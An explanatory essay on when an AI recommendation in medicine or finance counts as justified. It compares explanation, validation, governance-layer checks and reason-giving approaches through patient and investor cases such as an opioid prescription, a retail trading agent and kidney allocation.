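# Checking whether an AI recommendation is justified in medicine and finance

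## What it means for an AI recommendation to be justified

A recommendation to treat a patient or invest a client's money is justified when good reasons support it for that particular person. Doctors and financial advisers have long had to meet this standard. It now also applies to the output of AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools as well as answer questions. An agent might send a prescription to a pharmacy or an order to a stock exchange. Most agents run on a large language model, which plans a task in several steps and calls outside software to perform them, often without a person approving each one.

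The public already uses agents of this kind. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has chosen acne medicines for patients in Utah and sent the prescriptions to pharmacies (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). The pilot covers eight creams and gels but no pills. In finance, the American brokerage Robinhood has made trading agents available to millions of customers, who can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

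An institution can place a governance layer between an agent's proposal and its execution. This is a software or institutional step that allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person. A pharmacist does this by hand when refusing to fill a prescription without a valid licence number. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that control physical machines, the layer determines whether a proposed action may proceed, and under what conditions and monitoring. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, adds shutting the system down as a response in extreme cases.

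### Two proposals that pass

Suppose a clinical agent proposes oxycodone, an opioid painkiller that is legally controlled because it can cause dependence, for a 58-year-old woman with back pain. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) works through a similar prescription. Its example policy allows the prescription if outside sources confirm several facts. The drug must not interact harmfully with the patient's other medicines. The prescriber must hold a valid registration for this class of drug with the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US agency that licenses the prescribing of controlled drugs. The patient must be at least 18, and if she has transferred from another provider, her medical records must already have been released.

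Even if all of this holds, the pharmacy has the drug in stock and a log records every step, the policy does not cover the diagnosis, the dose or whether a milder drug would do. It also would not reveal that the patient struggled to come off opioids fifteen years ago, at a clinic whose records never reached her current doctor, or that she drives a school bus and would rather live with some pain than feel drowsy at the wheel. A hospital could add conditions, but Salfeld-Nebgen says explicitly that the model guarantees faithful enforcement of the stated policy, and that the organisation is responsible for making sure the policy is the right one.

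Suppose a man has told a trading agent to buy more of a chip maker's shares whenever the price drops. After a drop, the agent proposes to spend $60,000. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes a beta version in which an agent can read the account's value, buying power, positions, balances and order history, and can buy and sell shares on its own. The account holds enough money, the customer has authorised trades of this kind, and the brokerage keeps a record. But the $60,000 is the deposit on a flat, due in three months, and none of the data the agent can read shows what the money is for. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade and holds him responsible for all of them. It also warns that the product may not be appropriate for all investors, but that general warning doesn't settle whether it is appropriate for him.

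### Four questions

About either proposal one can ask:

1. Can the agent carry the action out?
2. Does the action pass the stated rules?
3. How did the system produce the recommendation?
4. Is the action right for this person?

Feasibility is the easiest to settle, since the pharmacy either has the drug or does not. An action is admissible if it passes every rule the governance layer states, including rules about permissions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent authorized to issue refunds up to a certain sum. That authority limits how much the agent may refund but does not determine whether it should issue a refund in a particular case.

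An explanation of an AI recommendation describes how the system produced it. A log supplies part of that explanation by showing which data the agent read and which tools it called, though it may not show which of those data decided the result. Even a perfect explanation would not establish whether the recommendation was right. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) separates four properties that people tend to conflate when they call a decision well documented. Conformance means that the record has the required form, which software can check, but a false record can pass every such check. Adequacy means that the record's answers are specific enough for a reader to use, and fidelity means that what it states is true. The fourth property, the merits, is whether the decision was right, and a record can have the other three while documenting a bad decision. Brandes notes that the Court of Justice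 of the European Union treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision is lawful in substance.

A prescription can also be right for a patient but inadmissible. For example, a dying patient in severe pain may need an opioid on the day her doctor's registration lapses. The institution may still have good grounds to keep a rule that sometimes gives this result.

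The bus driver and the house buyer lack an answer to the last question, where "right" includes "at least defensible". Two competent doctors can recommend different treatments for the same back problem without either being at fault. Nor does the outcome determine whether a decision was right. If the chip maker's shares double before the deposit falls due, buying them was still a poor use of money that the man could not afford to lose. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) accordingly ties justification to the benefits and harms that one could expect from a decision.

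### Motivating and normative reasons

The difference between a justification and an explanation follows an older distinction in the philosophy of action between normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines normative reasons, roughly, as those that a well-informed, impartial observer would judge to favour or justify an action. Motivating reasons are those that the person acting thinks favour the action and that guide her in acting.

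Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man named John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. A donation van visits his university every month, and he donates because he knows the blood service will test his blood and notify him if he has the disease. He could ask his doctor for a test but cannot be bothered. His motivating reason is his wish to find out, together with his belief that donating is a good way to do so, and it fully explains why he donates. It is a good reason in one sense, because donating would tell him what he wants to know. But John also knows that the doctor's test would tell him just as well and would not put other patients at risk from his blood. On balance, the normative reasons favour going to the doctor.

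John's motives are fully visible, and his act is still wrong. Conversely, a healthy student who gives blood only to impress a friend has a shabby motive, but there are still many good reasons for the donation.

The vocabulary fits a language model imperfectly. Babic and colleagues remark that machines generally do not have readily discernible motivations. For an AI system, a motivating reason can only be whatever consideration led to the output, with no claim that the system cared about it. Suppose the clinical agent proposed oxycodone because most earlier patients with the same diagnosis code had received it. That explains the proposal but counts little in its favour. The severity of the woman's pain and the failure of milder drugs would count in its favour, and whether those facts are true does not depend on what happened inside the model. If they are true, the agent has reached a sound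 proposal for a poor reason, and much of the dispute over explanation is about how much that matters.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a review article, compares normative reasons to forces in physics, each with a direction and a strength, so what one ought to do depends on how they add up. Pain relief is a reason to give the bus driver an opioid, but her history and her job are reasons against it. A written recommendation that mentions only her pain could therefore be wrong, even though what it says about the pain is true and relevant.

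### Grounds to believe and grounds to act

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) first distinguish, provisionally, between epistemic and moral justification. Epistemic justification concerns whether a model's output is reliable, and so whether anyone has grounds to believe it. Moral justification concerns fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected, and so whether anyone has grounds to act on the output. They treat epistemic justification as something like a precondition of moral justification, because a model that produces its output unreliably will almost inevitably fail to be fair or legitimate.

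An AI output can be accurate without giving sufficient ground to act. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* recounts that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked the cancer treatments it recommended by how far they lengthened life, without regard to its quality. Such a ranking could be correct and still put first a treatment that a given patient has good reason to refuse. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, illustrates the general point with a patient called Hannah. One treatment might prevent her from pursuing an activity that she finds very important, and her religious beliefs might exclude another. Choosing her treatment therefore also requires premises about what she values, which a more accurate prediction will not supply. Similarly, a well-founded forecast that the shares will do well over ten years is of little use to the house buyer, who needs the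 money in three months.

An algorithm must also be accurate about the right thing. Programmes in the United States that offered extra care to high-risk patients selected them with an algorithm that used past medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients, even with insurance, used fewer services, so the measure understated how ill they were. This failure doesn't fit neatly under either kind of justification, because the algorithm may have forecast spending reliably, and the mistake was someone's decision to treat that forecast as a forecast of need.

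### The system and the single decision

Huang and Grote use "justification" for the decision to deploy a model at all, which covers everyone the model will affect. Experts justify deployment by testing the model, auditing it and monitoring it in use, and the evidence is its track record. Huang and Grote treat an objection to a single decision separately, as "contesting" it, and the person who objects has the burden of finding the error. They acknowledge Dishaw's opposing view that the justification of an algorithmic decision must convey the reasons for that particular decision.

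The narrower sense is the one that matters for the bus driver. A system that errs in 2 prescriptions out of 100 will err about 200 times in 10,000, and she cannot tell from the error rate alone whether hers is one of them. The error rate does give her doctor some reason to take the proposal seriously, but it is harder to say how much when the doctor also knows something about her that the system does not.

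The Utah pilot moves from one standard to the other as it grows. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. From then on, a physician spot-checks at least 10% each month, so up to 90% may never be seen by a doctor. At that stage, the case for any one prescription rests almost entirely on how the others turned out, which is easier to accept for a low-risk drug such as acne cream than it would be for oxycodone.

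Babic and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a justification for each prediction in high-frequency systems such as algorithmic trading. They think the case for justification is strongest when a sensitive decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For cases in between, they suggest providing a justification on request, as in an appeal. A retail trading agent does not fit neatly under the trading exception because, although it may place many orders, each one spends an identifiable person's savings. A sensible compromise might be to justify the instruction under which the agent trades, and to examine a single order when it is large for that customer, as $60,000 was for the man with a flat to buy.

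### Where the views divide

There are four competing views of what shows that an AI recommendation is right. The first is based on the system, and has two rival forms that Holm calls the Explanation View and the Validation View. On the Explanation View, a clinician needs an account of why an opaque system produced its output, while on the Validation View it is enough that the system has passed tests as strict as those for drugs and devices. The second is based on the decision. Babic and colleagues hold that people can trust a reliable system without understanding it, so long as good normative reasons support what it does. In the third, Salfeld-Nebgen does not assess the agent's reasoning but asks for independent evidence, at the point of action, that stated conditions hold. The fourth leaves the judgement to a qualified person. Holm makes clinicians responsible for fitting an output into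 a fuller picture of the patient. HealthDay reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected to the Utah pilot, saying that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own.

Supporters of these views disagree about whether it matters how an AI reached a recommendation if the recommendation is right, and about how much a good record with other patients or clients proves about the current case. They also disagree about whether anyone can write down in advance the facts that make a treatment or an investment right, and about who should decide when the written conditions don't cover a case.

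## The views that ask for an explanation or for proof of reliability

The most accurate AI systems in medicine are often neural networks, which combine their inputs through so many numerical weights that nobody can follow how one patient's data led to one output. Researchers call such a system opaque, or a black box. Holm describes two views of when a clinician may use the output of such a system. Under the Explanation View, an explanation is necessary however well the system did in tests, while under the Validation View, good enough test results are sufficient. Supporters of explanation usually want the tests as well, so the two sides disagree only about systems that have passed their tests but that nobody can explain.

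### The case for explanation

An explanation can sometimes help doctors catch an error they would otherwise miss. For many systems that read medical images, software can produce a heat map, a copy of the image in which red marks the areas that most affected the output. If the output is "pneumonia" and the red area covers a label at the edge of the X-ray rather than the lung, the radiologist has good reason to ignore the diagnosis. The system's test record would not have warned her, because it gives the same accuracy figure for every image.

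An explanation also gives the doctor something to discuss with the patient. Holm takes an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts the removal of both breasts first and lists the side effects. She will naturally ask why this is better than a smaller operation. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not which features of her case favour the larger operation, so she cannot challenge the reasons for the recommendation.

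Holm concludes that the doctor cannot give the patient what she needs for shared decision-making, in which the two weigh the evidence together in light of what she wants. This position is narrower than the Explanation View as first stated. Holm accepts that a clinician may sometimes defer to a system on the basis of its test record alone, but asks for an explanation when the decision should be shared with the patient.

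When patients compete for something scarce, they also have an interest in knowing the criteria. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, discuss livers for transplant. For two decades most countries had given priority to the patients most likely to die soon without a transplant, using a score based on three blood measurements to estimate that risk. The United Kingdom moved to a system with 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, which aims to give each liver to the person in whom it will last longest. Both methods are linear, so anyone can work out how much each variable contributed to a patient's place on the list.

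Neural networks could predict more accurately how long a transplanted liver will survive, but they do not allow this calculation. Their designers can leave out ethnicity, occupation and place of residence, yet a combination of clinical variables may carry the same information and affect who gets a liver. A patient who drops down the list, and who may die as a result, cannot find out whether an irrelevant factor lowered her position. Rueda and colleagues conclude that accuracy helps make outcomes fair, but that a fair procedure also requires explainability.

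The public may care less about procedure than this. Rueda and colleagues cite research by Nussberger and colleagues in which people tended to give up interpretability for accuracy when treatments were scarce. Most members of citizens' juries made the same choice about kidney transplants. These findings don't settle what a hospital owes a patient who is denied treatment, who may well have voted differently had she known she would be. But a hospital can meet part of the demand for an explanation without showing how the system reaches its forecasts, by publishing the rule it applies to the forecasts and its reasons for using them. Rueda and colleagues are more willing to accept an opaque system if it only decides the order in which patients receive something they will all get.

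### How LIME and SHAP produce explanations

LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for explaining a single output. Both can work from outside the black box, by changing the inputs and recording how the output responds. (An agent built on a language model can also write out its own reasons, which researchers test with different experiments.)

LIME creates many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the system on each copy, and fits a simple linear equation to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The inputs with the largest coefficients make up the explanation. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, describe the result as a model of how the system works in this case and similar ones.

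SHAP divides the output among the inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's earnings fairly among its members. Suppose a system that uses only age and blood pressure puts the average patient's risk of a stroke at 10% and one man's at 30%. The estimate would be 18% with his age alone and 14% with his blood pressure alone. If age comes first, it adds 8 points and blood pressure adds the remaining 12. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 4 points and age adds 16. SHAP averages over the two orders, attributing 12 points of the 20-point difference to age and 8 to blood pressure.

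With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so programs usually estimate the averages from a sample, and the result can depend on which combinations are sampled. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of generating a SHAP explanation for a credit score twice, with a different random seed (the number that starts the sampling) each time. The two explanations identify different inputs as important, although the applicant's data and the system are the same.

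A local approximation can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose a system halves the dose of a drug once a patient's kidney function falls below 30 on the usual scale. For a patient at 60, the altered copies might all lie between 50 and 70, where kidney function doesn't affect the dose. LIME would then give kidney function a coefficient of about zero. A doctor who inferred that the system does not use kidney function would be wrong, and the mistake could matter a year later if the patient's kidneys had got worse.

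Cynthia Rudin, a critic of these methods, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. Gerdes (2024) explains in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* that an explanatory model that matched the black box everywhere would be identical to it. Rudin would rather researchers build models simple enough to read directly, and she disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

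Holm replies that many scientific explanations are not strictly true. The ideal gas law, for example, simplifies how real gases behave but still helps people understand them. This seems right, but physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, while a doctor looking at a LIME equation usually doesn't know when it fails. Durán and Jongsma, who defend the Validation View, make the related point that the explaining algorithm may also be opaque, so its users need some reason to rely on it. If that reason is its record in tests, the Explanation View depends on validation.

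A reader may also take more from an explanation than it shows. A heat map marks an area of the lung but does not show which feature of that area mattered. Holm notes that the doctor will probably assume it was the feature she herself finds important, and so feel that the system agrees with her.

Finally, even a stable and faithful explanation explains only how the system behaves. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". The system may rely on an input that is only correlated with the real cause.

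### Hal and the badminton

Muralidharan and colleagues show how this could affect a patient called Hal, who has to choose between chemotherapy and palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than a longer life. An AI system recommends palliative care as the option that will give him the most quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. A LIME explanation shows Hal that his liking for badminton weighed heavily in the recommendation. In the training data, playing badminton happened to correlate with the judgement that palliative care was best.

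Hal cannot tell whether badminton is a sound indicator of something that affects how he would fare, or whether the researchers who assessed quality of life for the training data put too much weight on being able to play one's favourite sport. Suppose that palliative care is right for him regardless of badminton, because chemotherapy would bring him more suffering than the extra months are worth to him. The explanation, though accurate, may then lead him to reject the recommendation and choose a treatment that leaves him worse off. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that knowing how a system reached its output is neither necessary nor always sufficient for deciding whether to accept it. They propose instead that Hal needs reasons that show how the treatment fits his values, whether or not the system used those reasons.

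Even so, it is not clear that Hal should disregard the badminton. If he has no other information, learning that the output depended on his hobby seems a good reason to be less sure of the output and to ask his doctor for the ordinary medical reasons for palliative care.

A supporter of the Validation View could answer that the test results already include any errors that the badminton causes, so Hal should still base his confidence on those results. But this holds only if the tests compared the system's outputs with the right answers. If the researchers who overrated sport also prepared the test data, the system would score well by repeating their mistake.

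### The case for validation

Medicine has long accepted treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. According to Rueda and colleagues, the philosopher Alex John London gave aspirin and lithium as examples in a 2019 article. Doctors had good reason to prescribe them because there was evidence that patients improved. London wrote that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine" and thought it inconsistent to demand more of an AI system.

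He also thought that the demand could do harm. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) quotes his warning that patients suffer when people put explanation above careful testing. If a hospital rejects an accurate system because nobody can explain it, and uses a less accurate one that everybody understands, it will misdiagnose more people, who also have grounds for complaint but will probably never know it.

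Researchers can test some AI systems much as they test drugs. Gerdes cites the first randomised trial of the safety of AI-supported breast cancer screening, by Lång and colleagues. AI-supported screening cut the work of reading the scans by 44.3%, and Lång and colleagues judged it safe. Radiologists still read many of the scans as part of the procedure tested, so the trial does not show that the AI system would be safe alone.

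The comparison with drugs supports only this demanding kind of testing. A drug trial measures whether patients who took the drug did better, whereas many tests of AI systems measure only whether the outputs match a set of recorded answers. A system could do well on such a test without helping anyone. The defenders whom Holm quotes accept this and ask for proof that patients' outcomes improve across as many populations as possible.

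Durán and Jongsma give validation a philosophical basis by applying computational reliabilism to medicine. Under this approach, a person can be justified in believing an output because the process behind it is reliable, even if she cannot follow that process. Most people rely on a thermometer in the same way. A single high score is not enough to establish reliability. As Theunissen and Browning describe the approach, developers should check the system on its training data, test it on other data, compare it with earlier and competing systems, and consult experts at every stage of the design.

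### What a test record leaves out

If a system errs on 50 of 1,000 test patients, the best estimate of its error rate with new patients is 5%, and the true rate probably lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Huang and Grote explain that this inference is sound only if the test set is large enough and the new patients come from the same distribution as the test patients, meaning roughly the same mix of people, illnesses and equipment. The calculation doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so supporters of validation can set aside the system's opacity.

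Conditions in real clinics often differ from those in which a system was tested. Google developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. Theunissen and Browning report that nurses in working clinics often had blurred or badly lit photographs, which the system read poorly or not at all, and that the system became a burden to the nurses.

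Even with similar patients and good photographs, a system that is accurate on average can do badly for a particular group. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan called Yaojun, for whom a model that is 95% accurate predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. An explanation shows that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. The prediction reflects the fact that vegans often lack iron, which can cause anaemia and so fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and patients with it tend to have too much iron. To contest the prediction, he has to argue that he is probably among the 5% for whom the model is wrong.

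The 95% figure is little help to either side. Suppose 10,000 people took part in the tests, 20 of them were vegans with thalassaemia, and the model was wrong about 15 of those 20. It would be right only a quarter of the time for people like Yaojun, but the 15 errors would barely change the overall figure. Developers can and should report results for separate groups, but the groups get smaller as their descriptions get more specific, and no test is likely to have included many school bus drivers with back pain and a history of trouble with opioids.

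An explanation helps Yaojun because he and his doctor know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, whereas nobody knows how badminton is related to Hal's cancer. But thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so Yaojun may still be at high risk for a reason unrelated to his diet. He has good grounds to demand a review, but it might confirm the prediction.

Some errors are easier to find without either a test record or an explanation. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an automated system calculates that her debt is too high for her income. The figures on file may be out of date. An explanation would reveal this only if it included the ratio of debt to income, and the bank could give her many true explanations that leave it out. It would be easier to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

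An error in what a system is built to predict is harder to notice. Huang and Grote cite the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues reported on in 2019, which used medical spending as a measure of medical need. The usual test compares predicted with actual spending, so even a perfect score would not justify a decision about who needs care.

LIME or SHAP would probably not have helped much either, because they would only have shown which inputs raised the predicted spending. To find the mistake, someone had to know what the developers had chosen to predict and ask whether it was the right thing to predict. Huang and Grote call this check construct validation.

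### An account from the institution

Theunissen and Browning argue that a clinician needs to know why she should rely on a system in her own practice, and that she can't learn this from an accuracy score or a heat map. She needs what they call an institutional explanation, in which the people who design and deploy the system tell her what they built it to do, which data they trained it on, how clinicians took part, how well it works in real use and when someone will next audit it. For instance, a doctor who uses a system to detect skin cancer from photographs should know if most of the training images showed light skin, so that she can rely on it less for patients with darker skin.

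Their main example is a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for the population as a whole. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they thought the prediction was a mistake and ignored the system. London replied that the prediction was accurate. Hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively, so fewer of them die.

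A list of the most important inputs would only have shown the doctors that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which already puzzled them. It would not have explained why, because no single input represented the extra care. The doctors needed to know that each forecast held only if the patient received the care normally given to such patients. Without knowing this, a hospital might send an asthmatic patient home because of a low score, and so withdraw the care that made the score low.

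Patients can use this kind of account as well. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend whose cancer had gone after gruelling chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make a recurrence much less likely, and the staff pressed her to agree. They could not tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it predicted most reliably or when anyone had last evaluated it. The hospital could have had those answers ready without explaining the system's inner workings. The answers would not have told her whether the lower risk was worth the misery of another round, but she could have judged how seriously to take the prediction.

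An institutional explanation also goes out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think the choice was defensible at the time because the alternatives were hardly better. Eight months later, the virus had mutated, different people were catching it, and doctors knew far more about treatment, so the original reasons for relying on the algorithm no longer held. Theunissen and Browning therefore want regular audits, and want clinicians to know when these will happen.

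The value of the account depends heavily on who writes it. Huang and Grote observe that an institution may not want people to find the errors in its decisions, because it could lose their trust or face claims for damages. A hospital that has paid for a system has some interest in describing it favorably, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the audits.

An honest account does not settle the individual case either. The bus driver's doctor might learn from it that the developers tested the agent only on patients with complete medical records. The doctor might then ask about treatment at other clinics, but only the patient's answer would reveal her history with opioids.

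Gerdes combines the two original views more directly. She argues that a system should go through a randomised trial in real clinical use, and that an approximate explanation should then help doctor and patient discuss the particular recommendation. She accepts less explanation when little is at stake. For example, a Danish hospital uses an opaque algorithm that scores knee arthritis to sort patients referred by their doctors for a scan, and a mistake there is unlikely to be fatal.

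### How the published arguments divide

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed the ethical literature on AI systems that support medical decisions. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed English-language articles from 2016 to 2024 and found 1,662 records. They kept the 44 articles that took an explicit position on whether such systems must be explainable and gave moral reasons for it. Of these, 17 argued for explainability as a default requirement and 27 against it.

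Most of the arguments come in pairs, with each side drawing a different conclusion about the same issue:

| Issue | For requiring explainability | Against requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with ordinary medicine | The evidence for AI systems is more likely to be confounded, and doctors can say something useful about their own decisions | Doctors already use treatments that nobody can fully explain |
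| Accuracy | Nobody has shown that explainable systems must be less accurate | The requirement may cost accuracy, and so harm patients |
| Bias | Explanations help people to find it | Explanations can make a biased output look reasonable, and regular audits work better |
| Responsibility | Nobody can fairly answer for harm from advice that nobody understands | Clinicians can answer for relying on a reliable system, or disagree with it and give their reasons |
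| Consent | Doctor and patient cannot decide together on advice that neither understands | Patients need to know the risks, the benefits and how the system uses their data |

The count of 27 to 17 may exaggerate how far apart the two sides are, and it doesn't show which is right. Of the 27 articles against a default requirement, 17 still ask for general standards of openness about matters such as a system's risks, training and intended use. Freyer and colleagues suggest that looking more closely at what people mean by "explainability" and "transparency" might reveal more agreement. Of the 17 articles in favor of a requirement, three reject LIME and similar methods as firmly as any opponent does, but conclude that hospitals should use only models simple enough to understand directly.

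In the other 10 articles against a default requirement, the need for an explanation depends on the circumstances. Several call for more explanation as the possible harm grows. Others would accept less explanation where a system offers a benefit that patients could not otherwise get, and Kempt and colleagues apply this to regions with few medical experts. These considerations can conflict. If an agent recommends opioids at a rural clinic with no pain specialist, the danger of the drugs is a reason to insist on an explanation before prescribing them, but the lack of a specialist is a reason to accept less explanation.

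## The view that a recommendation needs reasons showing it is right

Babic and colleagues agree that an AI system should be reliable, but they don't think either reliability or an explanation settles whether a decision is right. They argue that the person affected should get normative reasons for the decision. They call a system justifiable if someone can supply good enough reasons of this kind, even when nobody can follow how the system works.

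### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and demands to know why an automated system has placed him low in the queue. LIME or SHAP is supposed to give him a motivating reason, but Babic and colleagues think neither does, because a local approximation only rationalises one output.

Tom doesn't get a normative reason either, because nothing in these methods tests whether the inputs they highlight are morally relevant.

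Justifying Tom's place in the queue for a kidney requires moral reasoning. Someone has to consider how badly he needs the transplant, how likely it is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how his age and expected survival compare with those of the other patients. Some considerations, such as his race or religion, may be off limits whatever the consequences. A person can work through all of this from the medical facts about Tom and the other patients, without examining how the AI works internally.

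The attempt to justify a recommendation can also fail. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 people, in which the 50 white patients are aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and the 50 black patients are aged 21 to 30 and in good health. The white patients have the first 50 places. Tom, who is black, is 57th. This order is hard to justify, although if a lottery had produced it, which is possible but extremely unlikely, one could argue that the fair procedure was justification enough. Babic and colleagues do not say whether, in general, the procedure or the outcome should be judged. They think that a random draw might be right for scarce vaccines in an emergency but wrong for organs in ordinary times. Asking for a justification therefore gives Tom a better question, but there is no agreed standard for answering it.

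Babic and colleagues reject the objection that Tom cannot trust a system that nobody understands. Much as London did about aspirin, they argue that people can trust a drug such as paracetamol because of the trials and the agencies behind it. They also deny that understanding is enough for trust. Suppose that everyone can read the rules of an algorithm for allocating organs, and the rules are fair except that driving a red sports car cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth. People who learned this would rightly trust the algorithm less. But the example also supports the demand for explanation, because people could object to the rule about cars only once they knew of it. Babic and colleagues concede in a note that understanding a process can be enough for distrusting it.

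### The appeal judge

Babic and colleagues think that people should review an AI system's decisions the way American federal appeal judges review those of trial courts, by assessing the reasons for them and leaving aside what went on inside the system. An appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them. She looks for legal errors and asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound. She may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too favourable to the police, but legally this does not matter if the stated reasons are sound.

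They mention two limits to the analogy. The appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Also, an appeal reviews reasons that somebody has already given, whereas Tom is asking for reasons in the first place.

They treat the bribe as an extreme exception, but something like it could easily arise in finance. Suppose a brokerage has tuned its agent to favour funds that pay the brokerage a commission. The agent might still propose a fund that suits the client, and there might be sound reasons to buy it. But the client would have good grounds to look harder at those reasons, because the agent might have proposed the fund even if it had not suited him.

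Treating the record as fixed is a bigger problem in medicine. The bus driver's trouble with opioids does not appear in her records, so a reviewer who took the recorded facts as given could find the case for oxycodone sound. A medical reviewer must therefore be free to question the record.

### The facts that make a decision correct

The argument about Tom depends partly on the failings of LIME and SHAP, so better methods might weaken it. Muralidharan and colleagues' version does not depend on those failings. They count a system as explainable only if the account of how it works is faithful, and argue that even then the patient gets the wrong kind of information.

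The right kind of reason concerns what defenders of this view call the correct-making features of a decision, the facts that make it right. For a treatment, these include a likely outcome that fits the patient's priorities and evidence that supports the forecast. If patients are competing for care, they also include a fair distribution of that care. AI systems seldom work directly from such facts. They use inputs that tend to go with them, such as Hal's badminton, and a faithful explanation reports those inputs without showing which facts they indicate.

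The reasons must also be accessible to the person concerned. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who recommends a treatment without discussing it, and tells his patient to trust him because he has known her for thirty years. He is right about what suits her, and she has good grounds to believe he is. Even so, he has taken a decision that was hers to make. She needs an explanation of how the treatment connects with her own values, so that she can judge the connection herself.

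The same demand arises outside medicine. A parole board could tell a prisoner that a psychiatrist with an excellent record of predicting reoffending considers her still dangerous. She would still want to know what about her makes this true.

### Dave and the enjoyment of food

Defenders of justifiability illustrate the point with a patient called Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, and possibly remission. But they would probably cause nausea, loss of appetite, and blisters and ulcers in his mouth, so he would no longer enjoy eating. Dave comes from a culture where food is central, and he sees little point in living if he can't share the food he likes with his community. Palliative care therefore fits his values better, but he doesn't see this clearly.

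Dave's doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. A reliable AI system recommends palliative care, so she rechecks her reasoning. She thinks that most patients accept sores and a poor appetite in exchange for a longer life, and she can find nothing wrong with that. The system is probably mistaken about Dave if she has considered everything, and probably right if she has overlooked something. She can't tell which is the case from the system's accuracy figure.

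Susan would learn from a faithful explanation that Dave's ethnic group contributed to the output. This doesn't help her much, and, like Hal's badminton, it might lead Dave to refuse the care that suits him. An argument that included his enjoyment of food would show her what she had missed. She already had the clue, since she had typed his background into the notes herself.

Susan has to understand why the evidence makes the forecast probable, including how likely the side effects are and how much time the treatment might add. Dave can take her word for most of that, but he has to understand why palliative care fits what he cares about, given the forecast.

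The case is persuasive partly because it stipulates that palliative care is right for Dave. A real doctor would not know this, and the system could only guess from his background how much food matters to him. Many people from the same culture would choose the extra years. Susan would have to ask Dave how much food matters to him, and tell him how long the side effects would probably last, before either of them could rely on the argument.

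### A second model that argues for the first

Muralidharan and colleagues propose a design called Justifiable AI for producing such arguments. One model, which may be a black box, recommends a treatment. A second model writes one or more arguments for that recommendation, drawing on medical knowledge, the facts of the case and a rough outline of the patient's values. The arguments need not match how the first model reached its recommendation.

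The design is hypothetical. The closest existing system that Muralidharan and colleagues describe is one by Akata and colleagues that identifies birds in photographs. After one model has classified a bird as a Western Grebe, another points to features that distinguish it from similar species, such as its long white neck and red eyes. Choosing a cancer treatment is much harder, but Muralidharan and colleagues think large language models make the idea more realistic.

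In their example of how this might work, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. The first model, which has no information about the birth, recommends palliative care. The second produces an argument that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Her doctor checks that this is medically plausible. Alice replies that six months is exactly what she wants and that she can bear the discomfort. Her reply is a defeater, a fact that cancels the support that the argument would otherwise give the recommendation. She and her doctor therefore reject the recommendation, and she has chemotherapy.

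Alice gets a good result from a recommendation that was wrong for her, because she could see a mistaken assumption in the argument and correct it. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that an alternative, giving the model her values in advance, would be enough on its own, since a form that covered everything she might care about would be impossibly long, and her wishes could change the day after she completed it.

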